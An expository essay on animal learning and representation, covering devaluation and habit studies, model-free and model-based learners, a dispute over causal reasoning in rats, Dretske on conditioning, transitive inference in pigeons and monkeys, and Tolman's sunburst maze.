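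The same method works for Pavlovian responses, such as a dog salivating at a bell. Spoiling the food should reduce salivation at the first few rings if the bell calls up an inner state that stands for the food, but not if the bell triggers salivation directly. Rats provide evidence for both possibilities. When a lever slides into the box shortly before each delivery of food, some rats ("goal-trackers") approach the food cup and others ("sign-trackers") approach and handle the lever, although neither response affects the delivery. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* compares the two groups. Contrary to the paper's hypothesis, goal-trackers remained sensitive to the food's value after long training, approaching the cup less when they were full of the food. Earlier studies had reported that sign-trackers did not adjust. Knowing that a response is conditioned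 is therefore not enough to tell whether it depends on a representation of the food.

### What practice does

In 1982, Adams reported that moderately trained rats pressed the lever less after devaluation had made the food aversive, but extensively trained rats pressed as much as if the food had not changed. Psychologists call pressing that adjusts to the food's value a *goal-directed action* and pressing that does not a *habit*. The usual explanation is that the rat first presses to get the food, but repetition gradually builds a link between the lever and pressing that eventually controls the behaviour.

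It is not clear that repetition itself makes pressing a habit. Dickinson later proposed that a practised rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences any correlation between how much it presses and how much food it gets. Consistent with this, schedules with a low correlation produced habits after little training. *Motivational Control after Extended Instrumental Training* points to another factor. Rats trained while hungry did not press less when tested full unless they had previously eaten the pellets while full. They apparently had to learn that the pellets were worth less in that state. After long training, this experience had no effect. A second study traced the change to how often the rats had eaten the pellets while hungry, rather than to how much they had practised pressing.

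Sensitivity to devaluation can also increase with training, contrary to the usual account. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats showed no reliable effect of devaluation after two or eight training sessions but a clear one after sixteen. López, Soto and Bura (2016) also note contrary evidence on overtraining published in 2002.

Evidence from people is weaker still. A 2009 study of 31 people found that participants kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten to excess if they had trained for three days, but not if they had trained for one. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five failed attempts to produce habits by longer training.

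In one of these, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group had two training trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist's electrodes from the shock machine. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for the other wrist, and longer training did not reliably reduce the difference. A version with unpleasant noises used 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal. People given 96 trials were, if anything, more flexible than those given 48. In a third experiment, 43 people earned pictures of coins, some of which lost their value in an imaginary stock-market crash. They were as good at avoiding responses for worthless coins after 160 repetitions as after 32.

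The last two experiments copied the 2009 study closely, one in New York and one in Amsterdam. Participants in New York averaged about 1,900 presses in the one-day group and 8,600 in the three-day group, and those in Amsterdam averaged about 2,100 and 11,400. All four groups responded less for the snack they had eaten their fill of, and the amount of training made no detectable difference to this drop. In each experiment, the data were nearly four times as likely if training length did not affect sensitivity to devaluation as if it did.

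These results don't show that people lack habits. Participants in all five experiments made some responses for outcomes they no longer wanted, and de Wit and colleagues suggest that healthy people may form habits in the laboratory but easily override them. Later researchers had more success inducing habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a game on participants' phones, and longer training did make them less sensitive to devaluation, but the most engaged players tended to stay flexible even though they trained more. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reported inflexible responding within about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude between 30 and 50 per cent of participants, and they had not yet compared their measure with people's everyday habits.

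If pressing drops selectively after devaluation, the animal or person must have used information about the outcome. Continued pressing is harder to interpret, because a missing representation is only one of several possible explanations. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions can look like habits when the experimenter has not devalued the outcome enough. A person who would still quite like another crisp has a good reason to go on pressing. The person may also represent the crisp without using that representation at that moment.

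### Learned values and learned consequences

Two families of learning methods in computer science make the contrast exact. A *model-free* method stores a value for each action, based on the rewards that followed it in the past. A *model-based* method stores what each action leads to and what the results are worth, and uses these to work out the action's value when it has to choose.

Take a simple model-free learner with a value *Q* for pressing. After each press it moves *Q* a tenth of the way towards the reward *r* it has just received:

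*Q* ← *Q* + 0.1 × (*r* − *Q*).

Suppose *Q* starts at 0 and each pellet is worth 1. After fifty rewarded presses, *Q* is 0.995. The learner then eats pellets away from the lever, and they make it ill. In the model of this task in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, the poisoned food has a value of −1. But *Q* changes only after a press, so it is still 0.995 when the lever comes back. In the test without food, each press earns 0 and shrinks *Q* by a tenth, so *Q* is about 0.35 after ten presses. It would shrink in the same way if another food had made the learner ill, so this learner cannot produce the difference that Adams and Dickinson found.

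A model-based learner stores "pressing leads to a pellet" and "a pellet is worth 1". When the second entry changes to −1, pressing is also worth −1, so the learner has no reason to press even once.

The human evidence fits the view that goal-directed action is model-based, but not the view that habits are model-free. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people who relied more on model-based learning in a separate task also adjusted better to devaluation, while their model-free learning was unrelated to how well they adjusted. In the phone-game experiment, an exploratory analysis linked model-free learning to goal-directed behaviour instead. So the equations show which tests a given method can pass, but not which method an animal or a person uses.

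There is also a method between the two, called the *successor representation*. For each action or situation, it stores how often the learner can expect to be in every later situation, usually giving less weight to distant ones. It stores the worth of each situation separately. If *M*(*a*, *s*) is the expected number of visits to situation *s* after action *a*, and *w*(*s*) is what that situation is worth, the value of the action is

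*V*(*a*) = Σ *M*(*a*, *s*) × *w*(*s*),

where the sum covers all the situations. This learner doesn't work through the steps that lead from the action to the outcome. It keeps only the totals.

In a hypothetical box with two levers, the left lever opens a hatch to a peanut, worth 3 to the rat, and the right lever opens a hatch to a raisin, worth 1. All three learners come to prefer the left lever. An experimenter then makes peanuts aversive to the rat while it is away from the levers. A successor learner's entry for the left lever still includes one peanut, but a peanut is now worth −1, so the learner switches to the right lever, as a model-based learner does.

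Suppose instead that the experimenter swaps the locations of the two foods without changing the foods themselves. The experimenter then places the rat directly at each open hatch, with no access to the levers, and the rat finds the raisin on the left and the peanut on the right. A model-based learner can infer that the right lever now leads to the peanut, because it knows that this lever opens the right hatch and that the peanut is now there. The successor learner updates its entry for each hatch, but its entry for the left lever still lists a peanut, because it updates that entry only when it starts from the lever.

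| Learner | Lever chosen after peanuts become aversive | Lever chosen after the foods change places |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | left | left |
| Successor representation | right | left |
| Model-based | right | right |

Adams and Dickinson's test is like the middle column. It shows that the rat's pressing depends on a state that represents the food, but a successor learner would also pass it, and so would a list with the single entry "lever: pellet". By Artiga's test, the rat uses a relation, because it would do badly if its link from pressing to pellets no longer matched the box. But a few separate links fall far short of the navigator's chart. Passing the test in the right-hand column requires at least a little structure, because the learner has to combine steps that it has never taken in succession since the change.

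### Do rats represent causes?

In 2006, Aaron Blaisdell and three colleagues made the much stronger claim in *Science* that conditioned rats represent which events cause which, and reason with that representation. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) repeated the main part of the experiment with better measurements. They describe the original experiment and the dispute that followed in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*.

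The rats first learned that a light came before a tone. Later they learned that the light came before food. According to Blaisdell and colleagues, they combined the two into a causal model in which the light causes both the tone and the food:

```
            light          lever
           /     \          /
          v       v        v
        food        tone
```

The rats first encountered the lever in the final test. For one group, pressing it produced the tone. Each rat in the other group heard the tone at the same moments as a partner in the first group, regardless of its own behaviour.

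A rat with this model should react differently in the two cases. Suppose the light comes on in a tenth of all periods and always causes both the tone and the food. A press also always causes the tone, and nothing else causes either the tone or the food. If the rat hears the tone without having pressed, the light must have come on, so the probability of food is 1. If it has pressed, the tone would have sounded anyway and is no evidence of the light, so the probability of food stays at 0.1. Bowers and Timberlake compare this to a person who has just rung their own doorbell and so doesn't expect a visitor.

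As predicted, the rats that had produced the tone themselves put their noses into the food trough less often. Blaisdell and colleagues took this as evidence for "the core competency of reasoning with causal models".

In 2009, Dominic Dwyer and two colleagues offered a simpler explanation: a rat that has just pressed a lever is busy with the lever, so it spends less time at the trough. They repeated the experiment, recorded lever presses as well, and found that rats kept pressing the lever after a tone they had produced. The rats also spent less time at the trough after such a tone in two control conditions where Blaisdell's group had found no such difference. In one, the tone had come together with food, and in the other it had come before the light, which came before food. On the causal account, the tone should lead to food in both conditions, so it should not matter whether the rat produced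 it.

This result fits the original interpretation poorly, though Bowers and Timberlake point out that the theory can accommodate either result because it doesn't specify which training produces which causal model. They also find a flaw in the original reasoning. The tone is evidence of food only if the rat doesn't know whether the light came on. But during the test the rats could see that the light was off, so a rat with the model in the diagram should have ignored the tone whether or not it had pressed the lever. The prediction still follows if we suppose that some unseen cause produces the light, the tone and the food.

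Bowers and Timberlake trained twenty rats, ten in each group, with 24 pairings of light and tone and 24 of light and food. Earlier experimenters had counted responses in ten-second blocks, starting when the tone began. Bowers and Timberlake recorded every tenth of a second throughout the session whether each rat was touching the lever, had its nose in the trough or was standing at the far side of the box. Rats again nosed the trough less during a tone they had produced. But in the ten seconds before the tone, these rats had nosed it more than their partners had. Neither the causal account nor the competition account predicts this earlier difference.

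The competition account also fits the details poorly. For it to explain the effect, pressing would have to delay a rat's visit to the trough by about fourteen seconds, though the trough was only five centimetres from the lever. By Bowers and Timberlake's estimate, the correlation between pressing and nosing would also have to be below −0.8. The actual correlation was close to zero over periods of a few seconds and positive over periods of about half a minute. Pressing also did not keep rats from the far side of the box during the tone, since they spent at least as much time there as their partners did.

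Bowers and Timberlake suggest that the rats were going through a sequence of feeding behaviour. A hungry rat searches, pokes its nose into places where food might be, and then seizes anything the size of prey, such as a lever. On this view, a rat's interest in food is at a peak when it grabs the lever, and the tone happens to sound just as the rat moves from nosing to seizing. This explains why nosing rises and then falls.

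The best evidence for this comes from the partners, whose presses produced no tone. They pressed just as much, and their visits to the trough also rose before the press, dropped below the usual level around it, and then rose again. The drop therefore doesn't require a rat to reason that its own tone is uninformative. The experiment was small, with a median of five self-produced tones per rat, and it used a different strain of rat and a different box from the original. Bowers and Timberlake acknowledge that it doesn't settle whether rats can reason about causes in other situations. But the reduced nosing on which the 2006 claim rested can occur without a causal model, which researchers could see only after measuring what the rats did before the tone.

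### Does conditioning itself create representations?

Dretske, whose version of the receptor idea Morgan examined, was more willing to credit conditioned animals with representation. He reached this view in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) by asking about the rat's inner response to the signal for food, rather than about the food. Lockery and Stich set out his argument and replied to it in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (1989).

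Dretske starts from *indication*. One state of affairs indicates another if the two are strongly correlated, as a wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of vigorous growth. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever only while a light is on. Some internal state, *C*, already occurs when the light is on, but at first it has no effect on pressing. With training, *C* comes to cause the pressing movement, *M*. A neuroscientist could explain how *C* triggers *M* on a particular occasion without explaining why the rat's brain connects *C*, rather than some other state, to *M*. Dretske's answer is that *C* indicates the light, and pressing yields food only when the light is on. Because training recruited *C* for this reason, Dretske holds that *C* represents the light and counts it as a simple kind of belief.

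Lockery and Stich find that this account fits the biology well. They extend it to Pavlovian conditioning in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. If experimenters pair activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons with a shock to the tail, that neuron's activity predicts the shock, and its connection to the motor neuron for the withdrawal muscles grows stronger than the connections from unpaired neurons.

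By this standard, the stimulus-response link is enough for representation. A habitual rat that keeps pressing for poisoned food still has a *C* that training connected to *M* because *C* indicates the light. On Dretske's account, this rat would represent the light, but the devaluation test gives no evidence that its pressing uses a representation of the food. These conclusions are compatible because one is about the light and the other is about the food.

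Lockery and Stich object that Dretske's account cannot settle what a conditioned state represents. Monarch butterflies usually taste foul to birds because they store a poison from the plants they eat. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but lack the poison. A bird that has eaten several foul monarchs learns to avoid both species. Its internal state *C* indicates poisonous monarchs, monarchs in general, and the wider group of monarchs and viceroys. Since only the poisonous monarchs punished the bird, Dretske's account implies that *C* represents poisonous monarchs.

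Lockery and Stich think this answer is wrong, and use the rat to show why. Suppose pressing while the light is on only sometimes earns food. By the same reasoning, *C* would represent only the flashes on which a press earned food. But the rat presses on the others too, and nothing in *C* distinguishes them. It seems more natural to say that *C* represents every flash. But if *C* represents whatever triggers it, it can never be mistaken. A bird that avoids a harmless viceroy would then have no false belief about it, because the bird's state would represent viceroys too.

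Lockery and Stich conclude that conditioning is a poor model of human belief, because human beliefs can be false and can be far more specific than what a conditioned rat learns. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry, but not that his mother would be. Lockery and Stich still think Dretske found a useful way to explain animal behaviour. Complete wiring diagrams of two genetically identical rats would show how one presses the lever when the light comes on and the other does not. To explain why they differ, a psychologist would also need to know what the light had signalled in each rat's past.

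## A pigeon choosing between pairs: does it represent an order?

Someone who learns that Ann is taller than Ben, and Ben taller than Cal, can conclude that Ann is taller than Cal without seeing the two together. Psychologists call this *transitive inference*. Jean Piaget tested it with spoken puzzles and found that only children over about seven could solve them consistently. In 1971, Bryant and Trabasso replaced the puzzles with pairs of coloured rods, and even four-year-olds succeeded. Experimenters have since adapted the method for animals. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017), in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, count at least 20 species that have shown some form of the ability.

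The usual task has five arbitrary pictures, labelled A to E. The animal sees two at a time and gets food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. Once it does this reliably, it sees B and D together for the first time. The test uses B and D because each was the right choice in one training pair and the wrong choice in another. A new pair that included A or E would be too easy, because choosing A was always rewarded in training and choosing E never was.

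Von Fersen, Wynne and colleagues (1991), in *Transitive Inference Formation in Pigeons*, tried to teach six pigeons the four pairs of shapes. Two made too little progress to continue, and the other four reached the required standard after 125 sessions of at least 40 trials each. Each of the four then saw B with D twelve times, with no food for either choice, and on average they chose B 87.5 per cent of the time. Half the birds had learned the series in reverse, so a preference for particular shapes can't explain the result.

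The pigeons seem to have arranged the shapes along an internal line, like the pencil marks on the door frame, and compared the positions of B and D. That line would be a structure-preserving representation of the series.

### How reward could produce the same choices

Von Fersen and colleagues thought the pigeons did something simpler. According to their theory, *value transfer*, a shape gains value when choosing it brings food, and it also gains a share of the value of the better shape beside it. B appears beside A, which always pays, whereas D appears beside C, which pays only half the time. For each shape,

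*V* = *R* + *a* × *V*(partner),

where *R* is the value the shape earns directly, the partner is the shape that beats it, and *a* is a share between 0 and 0.5. If *R* is simply the proportion of a shape's appearances in which choosing it pays, and *a* is 0.2, the values are:

| Shape | Direct value | Share of partner's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | none | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.70 |
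| C | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128 | 0.63 |
| E | 0 | 0.2 × 0.628 = 0.126 | 0.13 |

A pigeon that picks the more valuable shape will choose B over D, even though it has learned only each shape's value. The values fall in the right order as long as less than half of the rewarded shape's value transfers to the unrewarded shape in each pair. At exactly half, A and B would have equal value.

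There is separate evidence that value can spread in this way. *Transitive inference in animals* (Allen, 2006) describes an experiment in which pigeons learned to choose A over B and C over D, but never saw a pair that linked the two sets. Choosing A was always rewarded, choosing C was rewarded half the time, and choosing B or D was never rewarded. The pigeons then tended to choose B over D, although nothing in their training ranked one above the other. Other researchers found a similar preference in four more experiments, but *Alternative accounts are preferable to value transfer theory* (Aitken, 1999) disputes that value transfer is the best explanation.

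B can also end up with a higher value than D without any transfer, because an animal's own choices affect how often it goes unrewarded. It soon learns to choose A over B, since A is always rewarded, so it seldom makes the unrewarded choice of B. C is rewarded against D but not against B, which makes it harder to learn, so the animal chooses D over C by mistake more often. Suppose that in 100 trials with each pair, it chooses B 5 times against A and 70 times against C, and D 30 times against C and 95 times against E. It has been rewarded for 70 of its 75 choices of B, or 93 per cent, and 95 of its 125 choices of D, or 76 per cent. A model-free learner of the kind described for the lever, with a running value for each picture, would then tend to give B a higher value than D.

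*Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility* includes this among several explanations based on reward. This explanation may be too weak in practice, since Jensen, Muñoz and colleagues (2015) report in *Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance* that learners driven by reward alone routinely fail the test with B and D.

Experimenters can check the explanation by taking the choice away from the animal. In *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength*, Giurfa, Lee and Macri (2025) held bees in small tubes and gave them one odour at a time, which let them fix how often each odour came with sugar. In all five groups of 40 to 44 bees, the bees responded about equally to B and D. The explanation predicts this, but free-flying bees in an earlier experiment hadn't preferred B either. Perhaps bees can't do the task, though wasps have passed a version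 of it.

### Setting reward against order

Animals usually choose more accurately between items that are further apart in the series, which psychologists call the *symbolic distance effect*. Von Fersen's pigeons showed it after further training on a series of seven. The effect is evidence against the idea that an animal remembers "B over C" and "C over D" and links them step by step, because longer chains should lead to more mistakes. But either an internal line or a set of values could produce the effect, since distant items would be easier to tell apart in both cases. In the table, B's value differs from D's by 0.07 and from E's by 0.57.

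The line and the values lead to different predictions about which training pairs should be hard. In the table, the largest gap between neighbours is between D and E (0.50). Von Fersen and colleagues added a new shape, X, above A and another, F, below E. Choosing E was now rewarded half the time, and by the formula the gap between D and E shrinks to about 0.0005. This pair went from the pigeons' best to their worst. If the pigeons used an internal line, D and E would also become harder once they were no longer at the end, but so would A and B at the other end. The pigeons did better with A and B than with D and E, as value transfer predicts.

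The theory does much worse when one pair appears more often than the others. Suppose pigeons see D with E ten times as often as they see D with C. D is then the right choice in ten out of every eleven appearances, so its direct value rises to 0.91 and its total value to 1.04, even higher than A's. Trial-by-trial learning has the same problem. In the earlier example, 1,000 trials with D and E instead of 100 would raise D's success rate to 97 per cent, above B's 93. On either account, the pigeon should now choose D over B.

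Lazareva and Wasserman ran this experiment, which Jensen and colleagues describe. Their pigeons first learned all four pairs equally and then saw only D and E for hundreds of trials. They still consistently chose B over D and did as well as pigeons without the extra training. Lazareva and Wasserman also simulated several associative models. After the extra trials, the models either chose at random between B and D or strongly favoured D at first. Lazareva and Wasserman's *Effect of stimulus orderability and reinforcement history on transitive responding in pigeons* also reports that two such models failed to predict how pigeons chose between B and D.

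In another experiment, reported in *Transitive inference in pigeons*, Lazareva and Wasserman (2012) measured the values of B and D separately, partly by testing how well the birds' responses to each persisted after rewards stopped. If pigeons choose by comparing values, these measurements should predict their choices. But the measurements did not correlate with the choices either before or after massed training on D and E. This is stronger evidence against the value accounts than a wrong prediction about B and D, because a different formula might correct that prediction.

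Extra training on another pair is less informative. In *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-* (Camarena, García-Leal and colleagues, 2018), pigeons given extra trials with C and D still preferred B to D. Value transfer also predicts this, because choosing D is wrong in all the extra trials. With ten times as many trials of C and D as of the other pairs, D's value in the example would fall to about 0.3.

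Jensen and colleagues tested three rhesus macaques and 33 students on series of seven pictures, starting with the massed training. The monkeys' sessions began with 40 trials of the last two pictures, F and G, in which F was always the correct choice. Then F appeared beside new pictures, all of which ranked above it. On the first of these trials, the students chose F about 80 per cent of the time, as a value account predicts, but they were avoiding it by the fourth. The monkeys chose F less than half the time from the first trial. Neither species had trouble learning the order of the other pictures.

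The monkeys could not have known that these particular new pictures ranked above F. But each monkey did between 20 and 76 sessions of this kind with fresh pictures, and Jensen and colleagues suggest that they had learned that whatever appears first in a session ranks low. A total of past rewards can't explain this, but an internal order isn't needed either, because the monkeys might have relied only on how familiar each picture was.

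*Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment in which four macaques earned smaller rewards for higher-ranked pictures. A correct choice of A earned one drop of water, B two drops, and so on up to six for F. When only neighbouring pictures appear together, B is correct half the time, so choosing it earns one drop on average, while choosing D earns two. A monkey that chooses by average reward should therefore prefer D to B.

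The amounts of water seem to have influenced the monkeys at first, and they learned more slowly than when higher-ranked pictures gave more water. Still, they learned the approximate order and were above chance when the experimenters began showing all the pairs. Whatever its settings, a model-free learner stayed below 60 per cent correct, even after almost 2,000 trials with all the pairs. This rules out a running average of water received as the explanation. It doesn't rule out a score based only on whether a choice was correct, because even the smallest reward showed that a choice was correct.

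### Learning ranks without looking for an order

Scores of that kind are enough for the basic task. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) proved in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* that a broad range of simple learning models choose transitively and reproduce the patterns of accuracy found in animals.

In the simplest case, the learner has a number for each item, *r*, and chooses the item with the higher number. Suppose that after every trial it checks how far the correct item's number exceeds the other's. If the difference is less than 1, it raises the correct item's number a little and lowers the other's by the same amount, and if the difference is more than 1, it does the reverse. If all the numbers start at 0, training on the four pairs brings them to

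*r*(A) = 2, *r*(B) = 1, *r*(C) = 0, *r*(D) = −1, *r*(E) = −2.

B now exceeds D by 2, so the learner chooses B. The differences are larger for more distant pairs, up to 4 for A and E, which produces a distance effect if larger differences make choices more reliable. Neither order nor transitivity is part of the rule. The choices are transitive because if one number is larger than a second, and the second is larger than a third, the first is larger than the third.

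This learner also passes the test that the value accounts failed. Once D exceeds E by 1, further trials with D and E change nothing, because there is no error left to correct. The amount of water makes no difference, because the learner learns only from which item was correct. If training starts with F and G, it will prefer F to new pictures until a few trials correct it, like the students but unlike the experienced monkeys.

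Real networks can also store something about a particular pair. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, use a number α between 0 and 1 for how strongly a network's internal response to a pair mixes the two items. When α is 0, the network has only a rank for each item. When α is 1, it is a lookup table with a separate entry for every pair, so it can learn any training pairs but has no basis for choosing between B and D. For any item *j* paired with an item *k*, the output is

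*r*(*j*) − *r*(*k*) for a new pair, and

*m* × *y* + (1 − *m*) × (*r*(*j*) − *r*(*k*)) for a trained pair.

Here *y* is the correct answer, 1 or −1, and *m* measures how much the network relies on its memory of the pair. *m* is 0 when α is 0 and increases with α. Typical networks with one hidden layer have an α between 0 and 0.3, so they use both ranks and memory.

A network with entries for pairs could memorise the training pairs without learning ranks. The models learn ranks because their training favours small weights, and a single weight attached to B helps with two pairs. However, Lippl and colleagues found that networks whose hidden layers change substantially during training generalise poorly on this task, although such changes help on many others.

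The combination of ranks and memory also fits a result that von Fersen and colleagues took as evidence for value transfer. They closed their series of seven into a circle by training the pigeons to choose the last shape, F, over the first, X. Every shape then beats one neighbour and loses to the other, so all the values become equal and the birds should be unable to choose. One bird stopped responding and another failed to relearn the pairs. The other two relearned them, but chose at random between shapes they hadn't seen together. The ranks also become equal in a circle, so a network can rely only on its memory of the trained pairs, which doesn't help it with new ones.

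Choosing B over D is fairly good evidence that the animal has some internal scale on which B is above D, because remembering the separate pairs isn't enough to produce that choice. By the definition used so far, the learner's ranks are a structure-preserving representation, since they match the order of the series and its choices depend on the match. But the values in the table are also in the right order, and a pigeon that used them would depend on that order too. Unlike ranks, these values record reward, and they match the series only while each pair appears equally often. The results of the massed training are therefore better evidence for a representation of order than those of the original test.

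None of this requires reasoning about the series as a whole. Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026), in *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, obtained ranks, transitive choices and a distance effect from least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data. Their team includes Jensen and Terrace, who argued in 2017 that only cognitive models, which relate items along an ordered dimension, could explain all the results. The fitted ranks do relate items in this way, but least squares is enough to produce them. Neurons might also produce such ranks, since *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations* describes a simple rule for changing synapses that can produce the rank signals researchers have commonly found in a parietal area of the brain.

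Joining two lists is harder. Suppose an animal learns A to D as one list and E to H as another, and then learns only that D beats E. The whole second list now belongs below the first, so B should beat F. Value transfer and the simple rank learner both leave B and F equal, because each was second in its list and neither has appeared since. The rank learner even puts D above C, contrary to its earlier training, because it raises D above E without moving C.

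To join the lists, a system must use what it learns about D and E to change how it treats items that are not in view. In the 2015 model by Jensen and colleagues, every trial updates the positions of all the items, visible or not. *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* describes networks that join lists in this way, after 30,000 practice episodes with shorter training sequences. An animal that could join lists without such practice would provide much stronger evidence of an internal line than a pigeon that chooses B over D.

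### Does the simpler explanation deserve preference?

Allen treats transitive inference as part of a wider dispute between associative and cognitive explanations of animal behaviour. On a cognitive explanation of this task, the animal compares any two items by consulting a single representation of the whole series. Many researchers accept the associative explanation by default until somebody refutes it. Allen asks why the mere existence of an associative model should count for more than an ordered-series model that fits the data. Programmers know how to build machines that store sequences, so a stored series is also a proper mechanism, though some people may feel that only associations are.

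Trying simple explanations first can still be useful. Value transfer led to the discovery that the pigeons' best pair would become their worst, which no published theory of an internal line had predicted. The psychologist Thomas Zentall, who tested the theory, also found the cognitive view useful as a source of experiments, even if their main result was better associative models. But being useful early doesn't make a simple explanation more likely to be true after it fails. Value transfer, though simpler than a ranked list, makes the wrong prediction after the massed training.

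It is also not obvious which explanation is simpler. Allen cites the primatologists Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney, who note that a baboon troop may have 80 or more members in a single dominance order. Eighty members form 3,160 possible pairs. Learning each pair separately requires only the simplest kind of association but a lot of memory, whereas a ranking requires only 80 positions. This saving counts against assuming by default that any internal order is needlessly complex. It doesn't favour ranks over values, since storing 80 values would take no more memory.

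Animals in social groups can also learn about rank without any reward of their own. Allen describes a study in which hens watched a stranger fight a hen they already knew to be dominant over them. If the stranger won, a watching hen never attacked it and gave way at once if attacked. If the stranger lost, the watching hen was much more likely to attack it and win. She had never fought the stranger before, so a value learned from her own encounters with it can't explain the difference. She might still be following a fairly simple rule, such as avoiding any hen that beats her superior.

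Allen answers "perhaps both" to the question "reasoning or conditioned associations?", partly because of work on the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Rats with hippocampal damage could still learn the separate pairs of odours but were worse than healthy rats at choosing B over D. The two abilities therefore seem to depend at least partly on different systems. Conversely, people may represent a task's structure without making the inferences that depend on it. *Hippocampal and medial prefrontal cortices encode structural task representations* reports signs of the task's structure in the brain although participants did no better than chance on the inferences.

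Individual animals may also differ in how they choose. *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* concludes that an associative model alone can't explain the choices of some of its hens. According to the *relational learning* page of Lazareva's laboratory at Drake University, damage to the hippocampus impaired transitive choice only in pigeons that weren't relying on reward values.

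## A rat running a maze: does it have a map?

A rat that runs the same maze every day for food makes fewer and fewer wrong turns. Most American psychologists of the 1930s gave a stimulus-response account of this, in which one junction comes to trigger a left turn and the next a right turn. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, their favourite comparison was a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought that rats learn how the parts of the maze lie in relation to one another, and in a 1948 paper he called what they learn a "cognitive map". Delmore argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that reading the paper as an early theory of inner representation distorts it. Later researchers have mostly read it that way, though, and they use "cognitive map" to mean a structure-preserving representation of places.

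### Learning before any reward

For *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats*, Tolman and Honzik (1930) ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with fourteen choice points. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day on. Until then, the third group had made about as many errors as the rats that never got food. After a single meal, its errors dropped to the level of the rats that had always been fed there. A Macmillan textbook describes the newly fed rats as running as fast as the others, or even faster.

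Tolman called this *latent learning*. The rats had learned something about the maze while there was no food to strengthen any link, and nobody could have seen it in their behaviour before the eleventh day. The simplest kind of model-free learner can't do this. It adjusts the value of each choice only from the value of the next one, so with one run a day the effect of the food moves back one junction a day and takes about two weeks to reach the first. Other model-free methods spread the credit over the whole run at once, but they would still have had no reward to learn from before day 11, so they shouldn't catch up overnight with rats that had been rewarded for ten more days.

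However, the rats didn't need a map for this. They could have learned a list of separate facts, such as which corridor comes after a left turn at the third junction. A rat with such a list can plan a run through corridors it already knows, but it can't work out the direction of the food across the open room, as a rat with a map could.

### The maze with eighteen paths

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) looked for this ability in *Studies in Spatial Learning*. They trained 56 female rats to cross a round table, enter a walled alley on the far side, and follow a raised runway that turned left, then right, then right again to a food box. Each rat made five full runs. On the test day they blocked the alley and attached eighteen new paths to the table, spread out like the sun's rays, which is why people call it the sunburst maze. Path 6 ended close to where the food had been. Paths 9 and 10 lay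 on either side of the old alley.

Every rat tried the blocked alley first, then went round the edge of the table and looked into several paths. The experimenters recorded a choice when a rat ran all the way to the end of one. Three rats made no choice within six minutes. Of the other 53 rats, 19 chose path 6 and nine chose path 1, the next most popular. Only about a tenth chose path 9 or 10, which a rat with a habit of running straight ahead should have preferred. If the twelve paths the experimenters counted had been equally attractive, path 6 would have drawn four or five rats, so luck can't plausibly explain the 19 that chose it.

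The only light in the room was a desk lamp behind the food box, and it stayed on during the test. A rat could have walked towards the lamp because it had always found food near it, which would not require a map. Researchers call this *beaconing*.

Tolman and his colleagues had thought of this. As Kim explains in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (2022), they pointed out that the rats had seen the lamp straight ahead on the last stretch of the runway, but would see it about 50 degrees to one side from path 6. Rats that approached the lamp from this new angle should also have approached it along the neighbouring paths, yet only five rats chose path 5 or path 7. But this argument counts equally against the rats having a map. The paths were ten degrees apart and looked alike, and paths 5 and 7 led nearly as close to the food as path 6, so a rat with a reasonably good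 map should have chosen them fairly often too.

### What the repetitions found

In 1947 Gentry and two colleagues repeated the experiment with the same layout and procedure, except that all eighteen paths were full length. Tolman's room had been too small for this, so he had shortened six of them and left those six out of the count. None of Gentry's rats took path 6, and 37.5 per cent took path 9 or 10. Still no rat took the shortcut when the researchers moved the lamp to the other side, used a brighter bulb and gave nine more training runs. In 1958 Birch and Korn shortened the same six paths as Tolman, and none of their rats chose path 5, 6 or 7.

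Rats might fail to take a shortcut because they haven't learned where the food is. To address this, Gentry and others (1948) trained 80 rats for eleven days in a maze with eight choice points, until they averaged about one error in every three runs. They then blocked the learned path and offered ten new ones. Over half the rats took one of the two paths beside the blocked one, although these led away from the food, and 5 per cent took the shortcut. So rats can know a route almost perfectly without showing any sign of knowing the overall direction of the food.

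*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) collects 13 published studies with 47 experiments, including the original. Animals or people preferred the shortcut more than chance would predict in only eight experiments (17 per cent). In 32 per cent they preferred a path next to the old route, and in 26 per cent they had no preference. One of the few successes involved four blind rats, and another disappeared when the same researcher ran a second group.

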